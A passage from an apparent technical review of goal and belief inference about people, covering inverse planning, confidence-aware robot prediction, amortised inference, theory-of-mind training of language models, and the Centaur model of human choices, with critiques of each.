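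The real data fit this account. In three groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the training data came from one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times prospect theory's, compared with about 1.4 times when it came from any other group.

### When assumptions are worth their cost

Bourgin and colleagues found that starting a model from psychological theory helped a lot with 100 gambling problems and hardly at all with 10,000. In the transfer study, the benefit also depended on where the data came from. A few thousand answers were enough for the black-box models to predict best within a group. More answers about the same gambles would not have helped them predict different ones, though training on three groups instead of one narrowed the gap.

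Assumptions help most when data is scarce or new situations are very different from those in the data. A flexible learner does better when it has plenty of data covering the situations where it will be used. If people's responses to familiar situations change, neither approach is automatically better, and both need new data or a correct account of the change.

The effect also depends on which assumption is wrong. Prospect theory misses some of how people choose, but its general account of prizes and probabilities still applies to new gambles. The planner's assumption that the woman enjoys windows would transfer badly, because it would predict detours to windows in every building. In the driving study, too, a wrong theory of the driver sometimes earned more reward, but partly by accident.

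Andrews and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted people's answers. Predictive accuracy is enough for pricing an insurance policy, but not for an assistant that acts on the preferences it infers.

### Planners with limited search

One repair is to replace the Boltzmann rule with a more realistic account of mistakes. People often plan only part of the way, find that the plan doesn't work and turn back, but the Boltzmann rule treats each wrong step as a separate slip. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) instead assumes that an agent searches for a plan until it reaches a randomly chosen limit, follows the most promising partial plan it has found and then searches again.

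The program SIPS keeps a set of guesses, each made up of a goal and a partial plan. As the agent moves, SIPS extends the plans that have run out and gives more weight to the guesses that match the movement. Extending plans only when they run out saves computation, since SIPS never has to work out a complete policy for every goal.

In one test, an agent in a maze wants one of three gems, some of them behind locked doors. It picks up a key, walks towards the doors, then goes back for a second key. SIPS then shifts its estimate to the blue gem, the only one that requires both keys. A Boltzmann observer still favours the yellow gem because it assigns substantial probability to an agent undoing its earlier steps. SIPS can also identify the goal when the agent has used its only key on the wrong door and can no longer succeed. Across ten such paths, SIPS's estimates correlated at 0.89 with those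 of eight human observers, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann method.

SIPS still has to assume a particular way of searching. In one task, agents stack lettered blocks to spell one of five words. From the first three-quarters of each path, SIPS identified the right word 87 per cent of the time when the agents searched the way it assumed. Accuracy fell to 43 per cent when they used a cruder rule of thumb to guide their search, partly because their behaviour was so erratic. In the maze, accuracy rose from 73 to 90 per cent when agents searched better than SIPS assumed. On the moves of five people, accuracy was 79 per cent in the maze and 73 per cent with the blocks.

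These results suggest that a limited-search planner can be useful without matching people exactly. But it only covers mistakes that come from planning too little, so a person with a false belief about the maze could still mislead it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also gave it a short list of possible goals.

### Losing confidence when a person acts unexpectedly

Another repair leaves the model unchanged but monitors how well it is working. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) reinterprets β, the rationality parameter in the Boltzmann rule, as a measure of how much the robot should trust its model of a person. The robot re-estimates β after every movement.

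The robot again uses Bayes' rule to update its estimate of β. Suppose it predicts that the woman in the corridor will walk to A, and starts by giving β = 0 and β = 1 equal probability. After she takes two steps towards A, the probability that β is 1 rises to 0.76. If she then takes two steps away from A, it falls to 0.15. The predicted chance that her next step will be towards A drops from 0.79 to 0.56, so the robot has to allow for her going either way. The real system uses about ten values of β. It also gives older observations less weight, so its predictions can become confident again when she becomes more predictable.

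Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated quadcopter flew through the same space. They compared the adaptive robot with two others, one with β fixed at 0.05, so that it barely relied on its model, and one with β fixed at 10.

| Situation | Adaptive robot compared with both fixed robots |
|---|---|
| Person walks straight to a known goal | About as safe and as fast |
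| Person avoids a coffee spill that the robot doesn't know about | Usually kept a greater distance, and arrived sooner |
| Person's last destination is not on the robot's list | Kept a similar distance, and arrived several seconds sooner |

Both fixed values of β were extreme, so the comparison doesn't show how much better the robot does than it would with a sensible fixed β between them. The recorded people also couldn't react to the quadcopter, which matches the system's assumption that they won't. That assumption fails when someone steps aside for a robot or deliberately blocks it.

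The robot can infer from a low β that its model is failing, but not why, because a spill, a phone call and an unknown destination can all lower β in the same way. Knowing that the model is failing is often enough to avoid a collision, since the robot only has to keep its distance, but a system meant to learn what people want also needs to know the cause.

A more serious problem is that confidence falls only when none of the candidates fits. In the coffee example, the window explanation fits every trip, and it fits better at a higher β. A planner that estimates β together with the reward will therefore grow more confident in its model while it is wrong about what she wants.

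Recent work has made this kind of inference much faster. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) estimate β and the goal together, so a person can seem purposeful about one destination and erratic about another. Their program draws many pairs of β and goal from the current posterior, simulates a walk for each on a graphics processor and counts where the simulated walkers end up. It updates its predictions 125 times a second, about 300 times as fast as comparable methods on an ordinary processor, and can follow several people at once.

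The program needs no recordings of earlier walkers, but it needs a fixed list of possible goals, such as the positions of items in a grocery shop. If a shopper is looking for a friend instead, the program's predictions of where she will go can quickly become less certain, but it can't infer whom she is looking for.

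## Amortised inference: a network that approximates inverse planning

The program that follows shoppers simulates many walks every time it updates its predictions. In amortised inference, a system instead runs its simulations in advance and trains a network on the results. The network then gives an answer for each new person in a single pass, without any planning. The name comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large initial cost over years of use.

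### What exact inverse planning costs

The computation needed for exact inverse planning is proportional to G × B × T, where G is the number of candidate goals, B is the planning effort per goal at each step and T is the number of steps. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* that G can be very large. In their version of the block-stacking game, nine to eleven lettered blocks can spell between 150 and 800 English words, and an exact planner has to consider how an agent would build every one.

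Inverse planning takes even more computation when people reason about each other. To judge whether Bob is helping Alice, an observer has to work out what Bob thinks Alice wants, which means running one inverse planner inside another. Each further level of "she thinks that he thinks" multiplies the computation.

SIPS saves some of this computation without a network by extending plans only when they run out. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with a method that computes a complete policy for every goal before the agent moves. The table gives each method's average computing time per step, including start-up time, and how often it ranked the true goal first after three-quarters of the path.

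| Task | Goals | SIPS: seconds per step | Complete policies: seconds per step | SIPS: accuracy (%) | Complete policies: accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 2.55 | 0.16 | 67 | 92 |
| Doors, keys and gems | 3 | 0.86 | 154 | 74 | 33 |
| Block stacking | 5 | 4.15 | 63.6 | 91 | 56 |
| Attacks on computer servers | 20 | 28.0 | 1,069 | 87 | 5 |

The taxi task has only 125 states, so computing complete policies was fast and worked better. In the gem and server tasks, the policy computation ran out of time before it produced anything useful, and the method did no better than guessing.

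SIPS still started with ten guesses for every goal on its list. With the 20 goals of the server task, it needed over six minutes before the first step, so it would be far too slow for a kitchen robot with a list of 800 goals.

### Training on simulated agents

Amortised inference uses the planner to make training data. It has four steps:

1. Draw a mental state *m* from the prior, and draw an environment.
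2. Run the planner to simulate how an agent with that mental state would behave there, and record the behaviour.
3. Repeat this many times, and train a network q to assign a high probability to the mental state behind each recording.
4. Give the network the behaviour of a new agent, and read off its answer.

With M simulated agents, the training in step 3 maximises

(1/M) Σ log q(mᵢ | behaviourᵢ, environmentᵢ)

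The open corridor from the first example shows why this produces a posterior. Of the simulated agents whose first step is to the left, 88 per cent want A. If the network gives A a probability of *x* after such a step, its average score on these agents is 0.88 log *x* + 0.12 log(1 − *x*), which is highest when *x* is 0.88. The same holds for any behaviour, because the mental states of the simulated agents who behaved that way are a sample from the exact posterior. A flexible enough network with enough data will therefore approach the inverse planner's answer.

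How much time the network saves depends on how often it will be used. Suppose that planning for one goal takes a tenth of a second. An exact update over 800 goals then takes 80 seconds. Simulating 100,000 agents, each with one goal, takes 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours. That is as long as 125 exact updates, so the network must replace more than 125 of them to save time overall, not counting the time needed to fit it.

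A network can also do just one part of the inference. In *Probabilistic programs for inferring the goals of autonomous agents*, Cusumano-Towner, Radul and colleagues (2017) considered agents that might detour through an unknown waypoint on the way to their goal. Their planner made thousands of random choices, so nobody could calculate the exact probability of its producing a given path. They ran it 10,000 times and trained a network to predict the waypoint from the path and a proposed goal. With these predictions, the program took about 115 milliseconds per sampled goal and gave accurate results. Two versions that chose waypoints at random were still inaccurate after a similar time. But all 10,000 runs used the same map and starting point, so another building would have required new runs and a newly trained network.

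ToMnet also amortises inference, in the sense that long training on simulated agents lets it answer quickly. But if it predicts that an agent will go for the blue object, it has no planner to calculate how likely an agent seeking that object would have been to take the observed path. In amortised inverse planning, the model that produced the training data is still available for checking the network's answer.

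### What can go wrong

Simulation makes it easy to produce labels and new environments. A network trained only on open corridors would still get the walled corridor wrong, but if the simulator places walls at random, the network can learn to output 0.5 there. The network remains reliable only in situations similar to the simulated ones, but its designers can choose what to simulate.

Training a network on simulated agents does not correct mistakes in the assumptions used to simulate them. If every simulated agent follows the Boltzmann rule, the network will make the same mistake as the planner about the woman who sets off to the left from habit.

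The amortisation gap is the part of the network's error that comes from using one network for every case. The network's answer for a particular person may be worse than the best answer of the same form that a computer could find by working on her case alone. A different error arises if that form is too simple, such as a probability distribution with a single peak when there are two likely destinations.

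| Source of error | More simulations or a larger network | Checking with the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Amortisation gap | Helps | Helps, if the network proposes the true goal |
| Too simple a form of answer | Doesn't help | Helps, if the answer still covers the true goal |
| Wrong simulator | Doesn't help | Doesn't help, if the planner makes the same mistake |

### Correcting the network with a planner

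The check is called importance reweighting. The network proposes some mental states, and the planner computes a weight for each:

weight = P(actions | m, environment) × P(m) / q(m | actions, environment)

Suppose the woman with the mug could be heading for the coffee machine, the kettle or the sink, and all three are equally likely beforehand, so we can leave out the prior. The network gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Under the planner, her path has a probability of 0.02 if her goal is the coffee machine, 0.10 if it is the kettle and 0.08 if it is the sink.

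| Goal | Network's probability | Likelihood from the planner | Weight of each guess | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee machine | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.029 | 0.1 |
| Kettle | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sink | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the network makes 100 guesses, about 70 will be the coffee machine, 20 the kettle and 10 the sink. Multiplying these numbers by the weights gives totals of 2, 10 and 8, which normalise to probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing by the network's probability keeps the coffee machine from scoring higher just because the network guesses it often. Multiplying the guesses by the likelihoods alone would give it 0.33 instead of 0.1.

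With three goals, the planner could have checked them all. Reweighting is worthwhile when there are hundreds of goals and the network can narrow them down to a handful.

The correction works only for goals that the network proposes. If it never proposes the sink, the corrected probabilities are 0.17 for the coffee machine and 0.83 for the kettle. They add up to one and do not show that a goal is missing. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore require the network to give some probability to every possibility that the model allows. With few guesses, a goal can still be missed. If the network gives the sink a probability of 0.1, six random guesses will leave it out 53 per cent of the time. One precaution is to draw a few guesses at random from the whole list of goals, though this requires more planning.

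### A network that is usually wrong

*Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (Jha, Le and colleagues, 2023) used a problem with two agents, Alice and Bob, to test how good the network has to be. Alice wants to put two of ten coloured blocks next to each other on a 20-by-20 grid, so she has 45 possible goals. Bob doesn't know which pair she wants, and he intends either to help or to hinder her. An observer watches both and has to infer Bob's intention. If Bob picks up one of the blocks Alice wants, he may be bringing it to her or taking it away, and the observer can't tell which without considering which pair he thinks she wants.

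Exact inference has to evaluate 90 combinations of goals. The amortised method uses a trained network to propose goals for Alice and a planner to weight the proposals, considering both possible intentions for Bob for each one. It was about as accurate as exact inference while evaluating only six combinations. Accuracy was much lower when random guesses replaced the network's proposals. A version of ToMnet trained to predict Bob's intention directly also did poorly.

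The network alone identified Alice's goal about 17 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for a random guess. If a network gives the true goal a probability of 0.17, six independent guesses will include it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for six random guesses. When the guesses include the true goal, the planner can pick it out. Jha and colleagues conclude that the network only has to beat random guessing. That seems too optimistic as a general rule, because a network only slightly better than random would need nearly as many guesses as random guessing does.

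Using more than six guesses didn't make the method more accurate, but it brought the method's probabilities closer to the exact ones. This matters for a robot that should act only when its confidence is high enough.

The second test was to predict each car's next action at a simulated road junction. Drivers could see only part of the scene, and they honked if they thought another driver hadn't noticed a car. Nine guesses came close to exact inference, which needed 72. ToMnet never predicted a honk correctly, and its accuracy fell as the cars got closer together and their drivers had to take more account of each other.

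The researchers trained their method on scenes with three cars and attentive drivers, then tested it on scenes with four cars and on scenes with three cars where one driver ignored the others. It clearly beat ToMnet and random guessing in both tests. The inattentive driver is the more interesting case because he didn't behave as the model assumed. All the other drivers, and Alice and Bob, were simulated agents whose reasoning fit the planner's assumptions exactly, so we can learn a lot about the amortisation gap from these results but little about real people.

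### Guessing the word, then checking it

The proposals don't have to come from a neural network. For their block-stacking game, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used a simple statistical model of which letters tend to follow which in English words. If an agent stacks I on top of N and K, the model may propose "pink". If the agent then puts T on top of P, "pink" is still a natural completion, but an agent trying to spell it wouldn't have buried the P, so the planner gives "pink" a low weight and the program drops it.

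The program makes new guesses after every move and checks each against all the moves so far. It can therefore later guess a word that it missed at first, which reduces the problem of goals that the network never proposes.

The researchers compared several ways of guessing. One completed a randomly chosen stack of blocks, favouring stacks that looked like part of a word, and another completed the stack the agent had just added to. The table shows the average probability the program gave to the true word.

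| Source of guesses | Number of guesses | Guesses alone | Guesses checked by the planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any stack | 2 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Any stack | 50 | 0.070 | 0.160 |
| Latest stack | 2 | 0.141 | 0.163 |
| Latest stack | 50 | 0.134 | 0.176 |

Extra guesses made hardly any difference without the planner, but with it, 50 poor guesses did almost as well as two good ones. All the probabilities are low because the true word could be any of hundreds.

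The study was mainly about how people do this. A hundred participants each watched eight of 16 scenes and typed the words they thought the agent might be spelling, adding and removing guesses as they watched. The researchers left out about a fifth of the responses because participants had never changed their guesses or never removed any.

They scored each model from 0 to 1 by how much its probabilities overlapped with people's. The combined model scored between 0.33 and 0.36, exact inference over all the words scored 0.31, and guessing without a planner scored between 0.30 and 0.32. When the stacking made an obvious word irrational, people did much better than a model that only guessed, so people seem to take the agent's planning into account. In scenes designed to mislead, people held on to their early guesses, as the combined model did when it had only two guesses.

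These differences are small, and two halves of the human group had an overlap of only 0.44. The researchers also tuned the combined model's guessing to match the same participants, while exact inference had no such adjustment. The version with two guesses was the most similar to people, but versions with more guesses were more accurate.

### Learning from behaviour without labels

A network trained on simulations may have no real person's behaviour in its training data. Two systems from 2026 learn from recordings of behaviour instead, and neither requires goal labels.

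Jain, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations*, built such a network for a robot car that meets another driver at a junction. They treat the meeting as a game, in which each driver's best plan depends on the other's. A game solver searches for a pair of plans where neither driver could do better by changing only their own.

In training, one network turns the observed movements into a short code, and a second network turns the code into a possible destination for the other driver. The solver computes how both cars would move if the other driver had that goal. Training adjusts the networks until the computed movements match the observed ones, which is possible because the solver is differentiable. The second network has to output a goal because the solver accepts no other input from it.

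After roughly 14 hours of training on a desktop computer, the car can infer the other driver's goal without the solver. It draws 1,000 possible goals from the posterior in about seven milliseconds. It still solves a game to choose its own route.

The hardest trials were the ones where the other car reached the junction first and turned left. The researchers counted a collision whenever the cars came closer together than they ever did when the robot knew the other driver's goal.

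| How the robot chose its plan | Collision rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Allowed for the whole posterior | 0.0 |
| Assumed the most probable goal | 0.78 |
| Assumed the goal that best fitted the movements, ignoring the prior | 17.05 |
| Drew a goal from the prior, ignoring the movements | 17.83 |

Before the other car starts to turn, going straight and turning left fit its movements almost equally well. A robot that picks the best fit may confidently pick the wrong one. The amortised posterior assigned probability to both, and the robot waited. In a highway test, the posterior also stayed broad when a slow car held up the driver behind it, which is correct because the driver's movements then don't reveal how fast they want to go. But none of the alternatives in the junction test computed a posterior by a slower method, so the results don't show how much accuracy the network loses by being faster.

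Jain and colleagues also gave the network a picture of the other car. In one set of simulations, blue cars always turned left and red cars always went straight. With the picture, the collision rate in the hardest trials was zero, compared with 1.57 per cent without it. The researchers meant the colour to stand in for something like a turn signal, but it is also a shortcut. A robot trained this way would be dangerously overconfident on roads where colour doesn't predict a driver's route. The game solver wouldn't prevent this, since turning left and going straight are both reasonable goals for a driver.

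### MindZero: a planner instead of labels

*MindZero* applies the idea to language models. A model watches somebody's actions, lists several possible goals and gives each a probability. It never learns whether it was right. Instead, as Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *MindZero*, it receives a reward for goals that would make the observed actions likely:

reward = Σ qᵢ [log P(actions | mᵢ) + log P(mᵢ)] − Σ qᵢ log qᵢ

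Here qᵢ is the probability the model gives to its i-th hypothesis. The first sum favours goals that explain the actions and are plausible to begin with. The second part, the entropy, favours spreading the probability over several goals.

In the example of the woman with the mug, the network's original answer of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 earns a reward of −3.75. Being certain that she wants the kettle, the best single explanation, earns −3.40. The exact posterior of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4 earns −2.71, the highest possible reward, so a model that maximises this reward is learning to do Bayesian inference.

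The reward penalises a missing goal less than training on labelled simulations would. A model that leaves out the sink but divides the probability correctly between the other two goals still gets a reward of −3.22. In training on labelled simulations, giving zero probability to an agent's actual goal would produce an infinite loss. This difference may be one reason why a model trained with the reward tends to settle on a single explanation too early.

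Instead of labels, training uses estimates of how likely the actions are. In a gridworld where someone is bringing two blocks together, a planner supplied these estimates. In simulated homes, a large language model estimated both the likelihood and the prior, so the small model also learns any errors the large one makes about people.

The researchers tested the trained models as helpers and reported the speed-up, which is how much longer the task takes without help than with it, so a speed-up of 20 per cent shortens a task by about 17 per cent.

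| Model that infers the goal | Gridworld speed-up (%) | Household speed-up (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Small model before training | −0.1 | 2.3 |
| The same model after training | 24.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.0 | 17.7 |

(The two tasks used different small models, with eight billion and four billion parameters.)

The gridworld comparison is somewhat unfair to the untrained models because only the trained model's instructions stated that the person always picks up the nearer block first. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash also kept changing their predictions, so the helper kept changing direction and never picked anything up.

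In the household task, the speed-up fell from 19.1 per cent to 17.0 without the prior, to 10.3 when the model could propose only one goal, and to 5.2 without the entropy term. Without the prior, a model could get a high likelihood by always proposing a goal that includes every object in the house, because almost any action looks sensible under that goal.

Twelve people then did four of the household tasks. The speed-up was 2.6 per cent with the untrained small model, 19.7 per cent with the trained one and 23.4 per cent with Gemini-3-Flash. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the last two, though with only 12 people they could have missed one. The benefit carried over from simulated people to real ones, at least for tasks like setting a table, where people's goals are easy to list.

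### Noticing that the simulator is wrong

A network gives an answer for any behaviour, including behaviour that no simulated agent would produce. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, proposed a way to flag such cases. Their network first condenses each dataset into a few numbers, and training pushes these numbers towards a bell-shaped distribution for simulated data. If the numbers for real data fall far outside that distribution, the simulator probably doesn't describe the process that produced the data.

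A later method, by some of the same researchers, also trains the network on real data without labels. In the kitchen example, dividing the planner's likelihood by the network's probability gave 0.029, 0.5 and 0.8 for the three goals, whereas dividing by the exact posterior would give 0.2 for all three. In general, the prior times the likelihood, divided by the exact posterior, is the same for every mental state. Training can therefore penalise the network for any differences between these values, even if nobody knows what the person wanted. This reduces the amortisation gap on unfamiliar behaviour, but the target is still the posterior under the assumed model.

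Neither method would reveal that the woman walked past the window because she mistakenly thought the passage was closed. If some simulated agents enjoy the view, her route looks normal and triggers no warning. The three ratios can match too, because the planner and the network both infer that she likes the window. To find her actual reason, the designers would have to simulate some agents who are wrong about the passage.

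## Language models as mental-state learners and as parts of an inverse planner

Designers who train a network on simulated people have to think of the mistaken belief about the passage before they can simulate it. They might not need to with a large language model. Developers pretrain these models to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, which describes people with many different goals, including people who take the long way round because nobody told them a passage had reopened. Written accounts often state both the belief and the action, so they contain something like the labels that ToMnet needed and that recordings of real people lack.

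Pretraining therefore seems to supply agents, environments and labels. But a model that predicts how stories about people continue may have learned how people behave, or only how such stories usually go. Language models are also harder to test than ToMnet. Rabinowitz and colleagues knew exactly what was in ToMnet's training data, but few people know what is in a language model's, so it is hard to be sure that a test is new to the model. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model further on one set of questions and testing it on another.

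### Training on theory-of-mind questions

*Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (Sarangi and Salam, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small model with seven billion parameters. The model wrote out its reasoning and then an answer, and received a reward if the answer was correct.

The questions came from three existing sets. Hi-ToM has template-based stories in which people move objects between containers, FANToM has conversations that people join and leave, and ExploreToM has stories designed to produce false beliefs. The researchers took 900 training examples from each set and trained a separate model on each of the seven possible combinations of sets. None of the models trained on a fourth set, OpenToM.

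| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FANToM, after training on it | 27.0 | 91.5 |
| Hi-ToM, after training on it | 44.4 | 82.9 |
| ExploreToM, after training on it | 57.5 | 85.1 |
| FANToM conversations with a new type of question | 43.0 | 40.9 to 45.9 |
| OpenToM | 59.2 | 56.9 to 61.8 |

In the fourth row, the trained question was whether somebody holds a false belief, and the new one required a list of everybody who knows a certain fact. The model trained only on FANToM answered 91.5 per cent of the familiar questions correctly, but did slightly worse on the list questions than before training.

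The results on Hi-ToM were stranger, because the trained model did better on the most complex questions than on the simplest. The questions range from what one person believes (first-order) to what A thinks B thinks C thinks D believes (fourth-order). Before training, the model got 65.8 per cent of first-order questions right and 34.2 per cent of fourth-order ones. After training on the first three orders, it got 73.3 per cent of first-order questions right and 94.2 per cent of fourth-order ones, which it had never practised. Sarangi and Salam suspected that the model was exploiting a pattern in the templates.

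*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports such a pattern. The rule is to answer with the place where the object was when the first person named in the question left the scene. It ignores everyone else in the chain, yet it is right 95 per cent of the time overall and 99 per cent on third- and fourth-order questions.

### Training on data without known shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues then checked eight question sets for shortcuts. They had a language model propose simple rules, turned each rule into a program and ran it on questions the model hadn't seen. If a rule beat the best trivial strategy by at least 20 percentage points, the set failed the check. They also tested whether surface features, such as answer length, revealed the correct answer.

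Four sets failed, including all three that Sarangi and Salam had used for training, while OpenToM passed. The 2025 models had therefore trained on questions they could answer with shortcuts, so their failure on OpenToM doesn't show how well the same kind of training would work with better data.

To find out, Zhong and colleagues trained models from the same Qwen2.5 family on sets that had passed. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised training, in which the model learns to give the right answer without writing out any reasoning. This table gives the percentage of correct answers on new cases.

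| Training and test | Untrained | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order questions, then second-order (OpenToM) | 45.7 | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| First-order questions, then second-order (ToMATO) | 62.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Scenes in an apartment, then five other settings (MMToM) | 47.8 | 67.0 | 80.9 |
| OpenToM, then ToMATO | 67.5 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| OpenToM, then ExploreToM | 62.0 | 63.5 | 71.0 |

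ToMATO consists of conversations, and MMToM combines video with text. The new settings for MMToM included a medieval castle and outer space.

In another test, a language model changed a detail in each story so that the right answer flipped, for example by replacing "like" with "dislike". On OpenToM, these changes lowered accuracy from 83.1 to 66.0 per cent for a model trained with supervised learning, but only from 89.1 to 81.2 per cent for one trained with reinforcement learning.

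These results are much better than those from 2025, but only those in the last two rows of the table are for transfer from one question set to another, which Sarangi and Salam also tested. The larger of these two gains, 9 points, is on ExploreToM, which had failed the audit. Two simple rules, "name the only room mentioned" and "name the last container mentioned", correctly answer 87 per cent of its questions, so a higher score there needn't reflect better reasoning about beliefs.

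Zhong and colleagues reported a gain of 2.9 points on ToMATO. Sarangi and Salam's best model gained 2.6 points on OpenToM, which they did not count as a significant improvement. Although the two figures come from different tests and Zhong and colleagues averaged three training runs, the evidence for transfer between question sets is still weak. It is stronger for transfer to deeper questions and new settings within a set.

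Zhong and colleagues think reinforcement learning works because the model learns to reason from the few sentences that determine the answer. In one story, Matthew loves bananas and somebody moves them away from him. While writing its answer, the trained model attended most to the sentences stating these two facts, whereas the untrained model spread its attention over irrelevant details.

As a further check, they gave the untrained model the trained model's reasoning with the final answer removed. The untrained model's accuracy on OpenToM rose from 46.4 to 74.7 per cent. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, although it may sometimes have revealed the answer before the last line.

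Reinforcement learning without written reasoning scored 78.7 per cent on OpenToM, lower than supervised training. But the researchers didn't try supervised training on written reasoning, so we can't tell whether the benefit requires reinforcement learning or only practice at reasoning.

### Does GPT-4o have a single model of people?

A model can answer many questions correctly without a consistent account of how mental states lead to actions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for such an account and did not require it to resemble a human one.

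In the first scenario, a man called Jason stands next to a closed box, and a covered basket is about 50 steps away. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason's beliefs about the contents may be wrong, and he likes at least one of the fruits. GPT-4o predicted which container he would open in all 243 combinations of contents, beliefs and preferences.

GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with a rule-based model that combined beliefs, desires and the effort of walking. They agreed with it more closely than with the simpler rule of always predicting the nearby box, even though that rule is right 85 per cent of the time.

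The second scenario was meant to have the same logic, with action and romance films in place of apples and oranges. A man at a film festival can go to a screening that starts in 5 minutes or wait for another in 90 minutes. If GPT-4o used the same model of people in both scenarios, its answers should have matched closely, but its action predictions had a correlation of only 0.48 across the two. When it inferred a mental state from an action, the correlation was 0.78 for beliefs but 0.18 for desires.

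The two scenarios aren't fully equivalent, though. If a box contains apples and oranges, Jason can take an apple and leave the oranges, but a viewer can't watch only the action parts of an action romance. A man who dislikes romance might sensibly wait 90 minutes for a pure action film, whereas Jason has no reason to walk to the basket in the corresponding case. This difference affects 2 of the 27 combinations of beliefs and desires. If a perfectly consistent observer took it into account, its yes-or-no predictions for the two scenarios would have a correlation of 0.78 instead of 1. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.48 is still well below that, but the shortfall is 0.30 rather than 0.52.

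The last test avoids this problem because it compares GPT-4o's answers within a single scenario. Muchovej and colleagues applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action predictions to calculate which mental states those predictions implied. They then showed GPT-4o an action and asked it for the mental state directly. Its answers didn't agree well with the calculated mental states. In an easier version, they added the mental state GPT-4o had inferred to the scenario, and it still didn't reliably predict the original action.

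They tested only the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expect other language models to behave similarly but leave the question open. The MindZero experiments included GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, but measured how well the models helped someone with a task, not whether their predictions and inferences agreed. The GPT-4o results therefore don't establish whether newer models have a consistent theory of mind.

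### Centaur: learning from ten million choices

Centaur learned from recorded human choices as well as from text. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) built it by further training Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Psych-101 presents each participant's session as text. Centaur reads the session so far and predicts the next choice, so it is an end-to-end learner that doesn't have to name a mental state.

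*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than psychological models built for each type of experiment. It also generalised to tasks outside its training data.

One of these tests used a game in which a player chooses between two rockets. Each rocket flies to its usual planet 70 per cent of the time and otherwise to the other planet. On either planet, the player chooses between two aliens, who may or may not hand over treasure. Centaur had trained on this game, and Binz and colleagues tested it on a version with magic carpets instead of rockets. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) reports that Centaur did better than several other models on the carpet version. But only the story was new, so this result doesn't show how Centaur handles an unfamiliar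 kind of decision.

### The critics' case

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) object in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur predicts behaviour without specifying a mechanism. A serious theory of memory rules out memories that become easier to recall as time passes. Centaur could learn to predict imaginary people with such memories as easily as it learns to predict real people, so its success explains little about how memory works. The objection matters less to an engineer who only needs predictions, but a correct mechanism would also help predict behaviour in new situations.

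They also point out that the original participants often saw pictures or had to respond in time, while Centaur read a description. Nobody had given the written versions to people, so it wasn't known whether people reading them would make the same choices. In their preprint, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as the first unified model of human cognition. Orr and colleagues say the published article makes a weaker claim.

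A later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (Orr, Cranford and colleagues, 2026), argues that Centaur does the same task in all 160 experiments, which is to continue a story about somebody taking part in an experiment, and that it therefore can't count as a general model of cognition. This conclusion follows from the paper's definition of a task, which includes the procedure a system uses to carry it out. Any system that always works by predicting text would fail by that definition, however accurate it was, so we can't use the argument to judge how well Centaur will predict behaviour in a new experiment.

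Da Pelo and colleagues make the more practical objection that training on human choices may not have been necessary for the rocket game, one of the tasks used to demonstrate Centaur's abilities. They gave ordinary language models information about the game's rewards, drawn from 150 simulated games, and report that these models predicted players' choices about as well as Centaur did. The comparison is rough because they estimated each model's probabilities by sampling its answers, while Centaur's score came directly from its probabilities. They warn against treating the two as equivalent.

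Other critics suspect that Centaur relies on shortcuts. Oh and Gobet describe two earlier studies, which found that Centaur kept much of its accuracy when researchers removed the instructions or removed everything except the participant's previous choices. Each study covered only four experiments.

### Smaller models of the same kind

Oh and Gobet trained 14 smaller models, with 135 million to 14 billion parameters, on Psych-101. They tested the models on new participants in the experiments used for training and on 18 experiments outside the training data. The table covers the eight models they consider most comparable. It shows the average probability each model assigned to the participant's actual choice (a geometric mean, calculated from the published losses).

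| Model | Familiar experiments, new people | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight trained models | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Worst of the eight trained models | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| Best model without this training | 0.52 | 0.42 |

The eight models performed almost equally well on familiar experiments, and about as well as the researchers' reproduction of Centaur, which reached 0.59. The larger models were clearly better on new experiments. All 14 trained models beat the best untrained one on familiar experiments, but only three did so on new ones. Training on millions of human choices was therefore often less useful for a new experiment than starting with a larger pretrained model.

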